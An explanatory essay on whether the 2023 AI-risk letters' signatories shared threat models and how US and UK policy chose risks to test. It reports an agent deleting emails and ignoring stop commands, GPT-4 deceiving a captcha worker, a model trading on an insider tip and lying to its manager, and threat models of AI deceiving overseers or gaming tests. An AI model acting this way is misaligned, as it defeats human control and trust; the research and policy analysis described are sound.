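# Did the 2023 AI-risk coalitions hold together once policy had to name specific threats?

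## What did the 2023 warnings say, and who signed them?

In the spring of 2023, scientists, company leaders and public figures signed two short warnings about artificial intelligence. The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The second was a single sentence about human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released on 30 May.

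Neither text explains in any detail how AI would cause the harm. Lawmakers, government testing bodies and the AI companies soon needed that explanation, because a statute or a safety test has to name a danger, set a threshold for it and assign someone a duty. How much the signatories could disagree at that stage depends a good deal on what they had signed.

### Four terms

A *threat model* is a specific account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and how severe it is. In one hypothetical threat model, a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a rented laboratory and kills several hundred people. A different culprit, route or death toll would call for different precautions.

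*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 case in which researchers showed that a model meant for finding medicines could instead be used to generate new biochemical weapons.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who signed both warnings, described one way this could happen. As DW summarised it in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a person sets a broad target, and the system works out its own subgoals, which help it reach the target but cause unacceptable damage that nobody involved wants.

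*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) gives a small example. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told her AI agent (a program that acts on a computer by itself) not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and continued despite her repeated commands to stop, until she forcibly shut it down. The fear is of a system that people could not shut down.

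The categories overlap. The institute's FAQ also mentions a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, tricked a hired worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Because people had prompted the model, the episode could count as misuse or misalignment, depending on how much of the deception they asked for. The two risks still call for different precautions. Checking who may use a model does little about a misaligned one, and a perfectly obedient model would still help a poisoner who had access to it.

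### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, but the public saw it about a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the full text to a discussion forum on 29 March, in *FLI open letter*, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Bengio's institute, Mila, dates his signature to the same day. According to the Future of Life Institute, someone shared the embargoed text on social media too early, and pranksters added false names before the organisers had a proper check in place.

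The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute conceded in its FAQ that "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, and suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above some fixed amount.

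The letter gives its reasons as four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. These are quite different fears. Propaganda is largely a matter of misuse, since somebody usually wants it spread. Mass unemployment could result from systems that work as intended and that nobody misuses. Only the last two questions concern AI that people cannot control. None of the four is about weapons or cyberattacks, which is odd in hindsight. The institute brought up weaponization only in the FAQ, a couple of days after the letter became public.

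The letter's first footnote is similarly broad. It lists *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, alongside a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. But when the extinction statement came out two months later, Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Readers could also focus on whichever part of the letter they wanted. In *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, Brookings identified the letter's "animating concern" as the questions on nonhuman minds and loss of control, and left out those on propaganda and jobs.

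Besides the pause, the letter calls for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to handle the economic and political disruption from AI. This is a fairly full legislative programme, with many proposals that a prospective signatory could object to.

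Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some signatories qualified their support almost immediately, and the institute replied that signatories did not all have to agree with the letter completely. The signature count is therefore a better measure of alarm than of support for a six-month halt.

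### The extinction statement

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who later founded a campaign group against superintelligence, started the second effort, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The center gave a similar reason for the statement in its preamble, writing that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for the world to give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with other dangers that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

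The sentence includes pandemics and nuclear war as comparisons of scale. It contains no claim that AI would cause either, no explanation of who or what would kill people, and no proposal for a law, pause or agency.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), for *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or the steps to prevent them. He said that a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks also thought people might object to small details in a longer text. The statement proposed no policies, but Hendrycks told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that he hoped it would prompt more thought about which policies could reduce the risks.

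The center had longer lists of AI risks but left them out of the sentence. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) that the center's eight categories of risk ranged from AI-designed chemical weapons and personalized disinformation to minds that evolve beyond human control.

More than 350 people had signed on the day of release. The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and from there it travelled to the major labs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) sorts the names into groups:

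- the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- senior AI scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, who share a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for their work on neural networks, and Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook;
- executives from Microsoft, Google and the three AI companies;
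- professors at Chinese universities;
- specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and public figures such as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which spared it the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

### Who stayed out, and who changed their answer

The press release also notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The most prominent absentee was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He disputed the threat itself. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Musk and Wozniak, the best-known signatories of the March letter, were missing too. Forum commenters on the launch announcement,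 *Statement on AI Extinction*, guessed that the organisers had failed to reach Musk or had preferred not to ask him.

| | Signed the extinction statement | Absent from it at its release |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed the pause letter** | Bengio, Russell, Mostaque | Musk, Wozniak |
| **Did not sign the pause letter** | Hinton, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky | LeCun |

Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also denied a claim in an early version that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also said the letter left out safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. Hassabis thought that a halt would bind only those who agreed to it, that it would need China's participation, and that nobody could monitor it.

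Hinton had kept quiet while he worked at Google. After leaving, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" because China would carry on if the United States stopped, as Daniel (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*. In the same round of interviews, he called the risk existential and close. His objection to a pause did not apply to the statement, which proposed no remedy.

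Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, had refused to sign the letter for the opposite reason, because he thought it asked for far too little. He wrote to Fast Company, for *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the statement was "a tent large enough to include me" because it rings true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect the worst.

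Meyer suspected that the sentence's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to the executives, since it made the technology sound powerful and required nothing of its makers. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the machine-learning site fast.ai, went further and argued that the regulations the executives wanted would entrench their own power.

The record from that month fits both readings. Altman had just asked the Senate for regulation and backed government licences for the largest models, which is more than a symbolic gesture. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, then partly retracted the threat. Hassabis has said he would have liked a further sentence on the benefits of AI, and that he signed so that credible people would be on record against the view that there was no risk at all.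 That motive seems plausible, but signing for that reason commits him to very little about what should happen next.

### What it means for a coalition to hold

People who ask whether the 2023 coalitions "held together" may be asking whether the members still name the same threats, whether they back the same policy instruments (such as disclosure, audits, liability, licences or a ban), or whether they still sign, testify or campaign together in public.

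People who fear the same threat can disagree about what to do. In the spring of 2023 Bengio and Hinton both warned of extinction, but Bengio asked for a pause that Hinton thought hopeless. Somebody who fears terrorists and somebody who fears runaway systems can also both support a licence for training very large models, since a regulator could refuse the licence on either ground. They will start to argue when the regulator has to write the test that applicants must pass. Altman and Yudkowsky acted together for one day in May while agreeing on hardly anything else.

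Signatories of the pause letter had endorsed, at least on paper, warnings about several threats and a list of policy instruments, while signatories of the extinction statement had endorsed only a priority. The signatures don't show what each person privately feared, but a signatory of the extinction statement who later opposed a licensing bill did not contradict it, because its 22 words don't mention legislation. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement commits its signatories to much more, because it calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

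A signature also represents the person who signed, not their employer. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, appears on the early list of pause-letter signatories that EMSNow printed in *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*. Within days, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, declined to commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. His position is not evidence that Krakovna had changed her mind.

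The same caution applies to chief executives, though with less force. When a company lobbies against a safety bill, its position may come from lawyers, investors or a policy team, and may rest on an objection to one clause. The lobbying does not prove that the chief executive has stopped believing what he signed. But he can overrule his lobbyists, so it is some evidence of how much weight he gives the belief. What he later says or signs under his own name is better evidence. Silence is the weakest evidence, as Hinton's last months at Google show.

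## Did the signatories fear the same thing?

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two computer-science students at MIT, asked signatories of the pause letter roughly this question in the weeks after the letter came out. *Why They're Worried* reports the answers of 37 contributors, and most of those answers had little to do with extinction.

### The pause letter's early signatories

The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, then nearly every early signatory at MIT, since a message from inside the university was sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They planned half-hour interviews about the letter, how far the signatory agreed with it, the state of AI and where the field should go. People without the time could fill in one of two forms, with questions about why they had signed and what made them nervous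 about AI. They were also asked to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as that a moratorium would happen, or that misaligned AI was a greater concern than maliciously applied AI. The paper's findings come mainly from the conversations and written answers.

Almost nobody who signed had much hope of a six-month pause, and several people thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, they said more cautiously that "many" interviewees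 were not primarily concerned about existential risk.

These signatories wanted the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators. Others hoped the public would notice.

Their fears varied widely. Several expected convincing falsehoods to become widespread, and John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, imagined a time when people could believe only what someone told them face to face. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, worried that a large unemployed population with no stake in society's success could turn violent. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states.

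Contributors also worried about misuse. Vardi expected better phishing emails, and Rosman expected cloned voices in fake kidnappings and perhaps, in the extreme case, poisons that could kill many people. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about countries adapting the models for war. Only a few contributors shared the letter's existential focus. One, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

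Nearly all of them did agree that companies were rushing out systems that nobody understood. Struckman and Kupiec illustrate this with an exchange that Stuart Russell described in the Guardian that April. Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals and was acting on them. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." That can alarm both someone who fears bad medical advice and someone who fears a machine takeover. A pause would appeal to both because it addresses the rush without specifying what harm the rush will cause.

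The agreement ended when the students asked about remedies:

- Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. He wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise the training data and methods.
- Rosman wanted to limit public access to the largest models.
- Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well), wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone.
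- Vardi, Isola and an anonymous respondent raised, with varying degrees of certainty, the kind of control that governments apply to nuclear and biological weapons.
- Koppel thought that developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe.

Most surprisingly, Vardi was willing to consider one of the strictest regimes proposed, even though he had told the students that "doomsday is not upon us". Evidently, what a signatory feared was a poor guide to which policies he would accept.

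This is weak evidence for claims about more than 30,000 people. The paper was coursework for an MIT class and was not peer reviewed, and its authors admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About one in four of the people they emailed replied. Signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed, which would inflate the share of doubters. One of the people quoted, a retired Microsoft vice president, had not signed. But the interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, so misquotation is not a major concern.

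We can't tell from the study how common each fear was, but it shows that some experts whom the Future of Life Institute had approached before publication signed without fearing extinction or expecting a pause.

### Schneier and the word "extinction"

Signing the extinction statement did not necessarily mean fearing extinction, even though the statement names that outcome. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security technologist, signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which to him meant a risk worth taking seriously without panicking, and he had taken the statement to mean the same.

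He had been thinking of a talk he gave that spring, in which he grouped AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as technologies outgrowing our systems of governance. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

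Schneier had a different catastrophe in mind. He worried about AI and robots because they act on the physical world and are vulnerable to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every copy of a system at once. That is mostly a fear of misuse. He also agreed with a guess in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate.

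One signatory's misreading does not show how many others made the same mistake, but it is an understandable one. People usually fear pandemics and nuclear wars because they could kill very many people, and few expect either to kill everyone. A reader who starts from those comparisons will therefore imagine a disaster well short of extinction.

### What five leading signatories named

Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Amodei and Altman all described their fears at greater length in 2023.

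Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the extinction statement came out. Asked for his worst fear, he said in general terms that the industry could do significant harm to the world. He was more specific about manipulation, especially models that could feed people disinformation in individual conversations before an election. But for licensing, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, which is a test for loss of control.

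Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee in July and sorted the dangers by when he expected them. He gave most attention to biology, estimating that within two or three years AI systems might supply the missing steps that would let many more people carry out a large biological attack. He placed the danger of systems that act autonomously and escape human control further in the future.

Russell and Bengio testified at the same hearing. Russell's central question was how people could permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. Bengio covered both misuse and misalignment, asking senators to consider who has access to powerful systems as well as whether those systems act as intended.

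In interviews after he left Google, Hinton talked about false images and text that ordinary people could not tell from the truth, lost jobs, and bad actors. He also feared that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control.

All five feared more than one thing and differed mostly in which fear they put first. Some of that difference probably reflects the audience, because senators ask about elections and jobs, but the order still matters to someone drafting a law. Amodei expected models to be able to help with a biological attack within three years, and a regulator can test for that. Russell asked how to build controllable machines at all, and it is much less obvious what a regulator would measure.

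### The Center for AI Safety's own list

The organisers of the extinction statement had several threat models of their own. The month after its release, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divided the dangers into four categories by cause.

| Category | Kind of cause | Examples | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pathogens, propaganda, mass surveillance | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
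| AI race | Environmental or structural | Automated warfare, mass unemployment, people ceding control to AI systems | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Leaked or stolen models, weak safety culture | Internal and external audits, several layers of defence, information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the system | Systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive their overseers | Research on keeping AI controllable |

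The chapter on malicious use begins with the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, in which a cult killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned that AI could make more people capable of such attacks. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number. They also describe the 2022 drug-discovery experiment that the Future of Life Institute had mentioned, in which researchers changed a model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

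The chapter on rogue AIs describes how a system could cause harm without anyone intending it. Developers give the system an objective that only approximates what they want, and it optimises that objective to an extreme degree. Its goals may also change as it adapts to new surroundings. The system may seek power because power can help with many different goals. It may also appear obedient while people are watching.

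The categories divide causes, so the same outcome can appear in several of them. Loss of control, for example, could happen because a malicious person releases an uncontrolled agent on purpose, because competing companies hand over control bit by bit to keep up with rivals, or because a system takes it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some of their catastrophes are incompatible, and say they preferred to ask what could go wrong rather than settle on one story. This seems reasonable for an overview, but it also means that two people could each accept part of the overview and have hardly any threat model in common.

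### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

Some researchers who also wanted AI regulated thought the letters made things worse. Bender, Gebru and colleagues, whose paper "Stochastic Parrots" the pause letter had cited, responded within days in a statement on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They welcomed the proposal for watermarks but objected that the letter dealt with none of the ongoing harms. They named the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown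 Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks, but argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the letter focused on a speculative version of each. On misinformation, they thought careless reliance on chatbots was a bigger problem than propaganda campaigns, and cited the news site CNET, which had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. On safety, they named chatbots that leaked confidential data and assistants that attackers could hijack.

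In Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the distraction, exaggerated claims about AI's power advertise the companies' products, and fear of malicious users gives the companies an excuse to keep their models secret, which makes the models harder for outsiders to study. The two wanted regulators to apply product safety and consumer protection law to AI.

Oddly, the critics' list closely resembles what the signatories told Struckman and Kupiec. Winfield was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators, and several other signatories complained about concentrated power and misinformation. The critics' objection has some merit as a criticism of the letter's emphasis, but it is less accurate as a description of the people who signed.

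Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found much the same in the wider quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". People in both camps distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. They argue that the crux is how likely people think it is that AI systems will escape control. People who think the chance is negligible see work on that risk as a waste of money and attention, while those who think it likely compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The two sides also disagree about whether attention is zero-sum, which experiments could test.

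Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risk from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

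The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it went up by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have gone down. The table gives the change in those ratings, with a P value that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once. A small P value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

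| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only the impact rating in the second study fell. That result narrowly missed the usual significance cutoff of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

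This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about biased or careless AI. But the critics were mostly worried about how institutions would divide their attention and money. A survey participant can give two dangers high scores without choosing between them, whereas a legislator has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

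*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticizes the institutional version of the argument, including the step that talk of extinction brought hype and investment to AI. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry about extinction. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms. It also accepts that a warning could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down the harms of existing ones.

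The extinction statement is abstract, but it does not play down present harms. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Any evidence that the statement crowded out other concerns would have to come from what governments and funders did afterwards, such as which risks they paid people to test for and which they left to others.

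## Which risks did governments and safety institutes choose?

Within two months of the extinction statement, governments began choosing which risks to focus on. Between July and November 2023, officials in Washington and then delegates to a summit in Britain agreed on three texts that described the danger specifically enough for testing to begin.

### The White House list

On 21 July, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The testers were to give "significant attention" to:

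- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop or acquire;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- what happens when models use tools and interact with other systems, including physical ones;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Weapons and hacking are mostly misuse risks. Self-replication comes closest to loss of control, although a person could also order a model to copy itself. The list leaves out models that deceive their overseers or pursue their own goals. It does include bias, the kind of harm that the pause letter's critics had accused its organisers of ignoring. The officials didn't have to rank the risks, so they could include something for almost everyone.

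The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4. The pause letter had asked companies to stop training models above roughly the same threshold. The companies instead promised to test models above that threshold and publish reports, but they named no test result that would lead them to withhold a model. Meta agreed to the commitments even though none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement, which suggests that a company could accept them without sharing the signatories' fear of extinction.

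### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that its developers train on broad data, generally without human labelling, and that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also has to be useful in many contexts, and good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or easy to modify so that it becomes good at them. Biden gave three examples of such risks:

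1. substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear);
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Any one of them was enough, and safeguards did not exempt a model.

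The third example put loss of control into a federal definition alongside weapons and hacking, but it is looser than the other two. It doesn't specify who does the evading, so it could cover a model that hides its actions from its developer or a criminal who uses a model to hide from an inspector. It also concerns a model's capabilities, and a model can be good at deception without having any aim of its own.

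The order's more practical parts then omit deception. Companies had to report their red-team results to the government. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, wrote testing guidance, those reports had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biden also told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what NIST's benchmarks should cover. On their own, these instructions gave officials little reason to test whether a model deceives people.

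The order required companies to report based on how much computation they used to train a model. The interim threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters set no separate threshold for the risk of a model evading control, and it's hard to see what they could have measured to set one.

The reporting duty was compulsory, unlike the July commitments, but it required only disclosure. It lasted until President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

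### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government announced in its *AI Safety Summit introduction* that the summit would focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of serious danger from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and tied the control issues to whether AI systems do what people want.

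The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest official pairing of misuse and loss of control from 2023, and the delegates gave neither priority. In the same paragraph, though, they wrote that they were especially concerned about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a human attacker is much easier to imagine than an AI system that escapes control. Earlier in the text, they treated bias, privacy and fairness as issues for all AI, not only the most advanced models.

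| | White House commitments | Executive Order 14110 | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking | CBRN weapons; hacking | "Intentional misuse", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| **Control** | Self-replication | Evading oversight through deception; self-replication | "Unintended issues of control" |
| **Other harms** | Bias and discrimination | Fraud, bias, disinformation and job losses, elsewhere in the order | Disinformation; bias and privacy, elsewhere in the text |
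| **What followed** | Voluntary tests and reports | Compulsory reports | Research and further summits |

The extinction statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only as comparisons. The American texts treated biological weapons as a way AI itself might cause a disaster, and the order treated nuclear weapons the same way. Signatories who feared a machine takeover and those who feared terrorists could both still find their concern in each text, but the texts described the terrorists' methods in much more detail.

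The Bletchley delegates promised only to identify and understand the risks and to act "as appropriate", and each country could classify risks based on its own circumstances. A government that thought loss of control was far-fetched could therefore endorse the declaration.

### What the UK institute tested first

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute at the summit. PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'* quotes a launch statement in which officials promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control of AI completely.

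The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the institute's priorities in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

- *Dual-use capabilities*, meaning help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and acquiring weapons.
- *Societal impacts*, such as biased outputs, invasions of privacy and damage to trust in institutions.
- *System safety and security*, or how easily an attacker can get around a model's safeguards.
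- *Loss of control*, including whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate by itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

The department added that the institute might also track whether AI systems can help create more powerful ones. The institute was not a regulator, could not block a release and would not certify any system as safe. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, repeated the four priorities without objection in *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

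Three months later, the heading "loss of control" had become "autonomous systems". The AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it had started with risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills or could find a partner with them. Under misuse, it chose to focus on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological capabilities. The autonomy work would cover systems that copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, or build AI models more capable than themselves.

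The demonstrations at the summit show how different the two kinds of work were. For misuse, security experts from Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into tasks and scored language models on each one against expert performance. Other researchers gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. But the cyber scores relied on experts' judgement, with no comparison group of novices working without a model. And someone who can answer microbiology questions is still a long way from making a weapon.

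The autonomy demonstrations were closer to case studies. In one, the research organisation METR told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned the scam, researched the student and drafted an email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. In another, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, had a model manage an imaginary company's shares. The model knew that insider trading was illegal, but when researchers put it under pressure and gave it an inside tip, it traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards. The institute warned that this single example did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

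### Why misuse came first

A biological attack is a known harm, whereas nobody has experience of an AI system permanently escaping human control. Governments have experience with nerve agents and pathogens, employ people who understand them, and hold secrets that companies cannot see. DSIT gave this as a reason for having a public institute, arguing that only governments could run tests that require very sensitive knowledge.

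Human experts can also provide a baseline for judging a model. In November 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported the first test that the British institute and its new American counterpart ran together on a model before its release. The model did significantly worse than human experts on most multiple-choice questions about biological research tasks. When the American testers gave it software tools for biology, it sometimes did better than the experts. In cybersecurity, the British testers found that it solved 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best other model they tested. Officials can compare results like these from one model to the next.

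But some abilities relevant to loss of control can be scored too. In the same exercise, the US institute asked the model to improve other machine-learning models and scored the results from 0%, for no improvement, to 100%, for the most that humans had achieved. The model averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. This roughly measures progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The institutes tested the same category of abilities in OpenAI's o1 model, according to NIST.

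A model's intentions are harder to test than its abilities. In misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so testers mainly need to know how much the model would help. A model that can copy itself poses a different kind of danger only if it would do so without being told to, and a test of ability does not settle that. A deceptive model might also behave well because it has recognised the test. Testers could therefore give a minister a reasonably clear answer about hacking and a much vaguer one about loss of control, even if they took both risks equally seriously.

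### From safety to security

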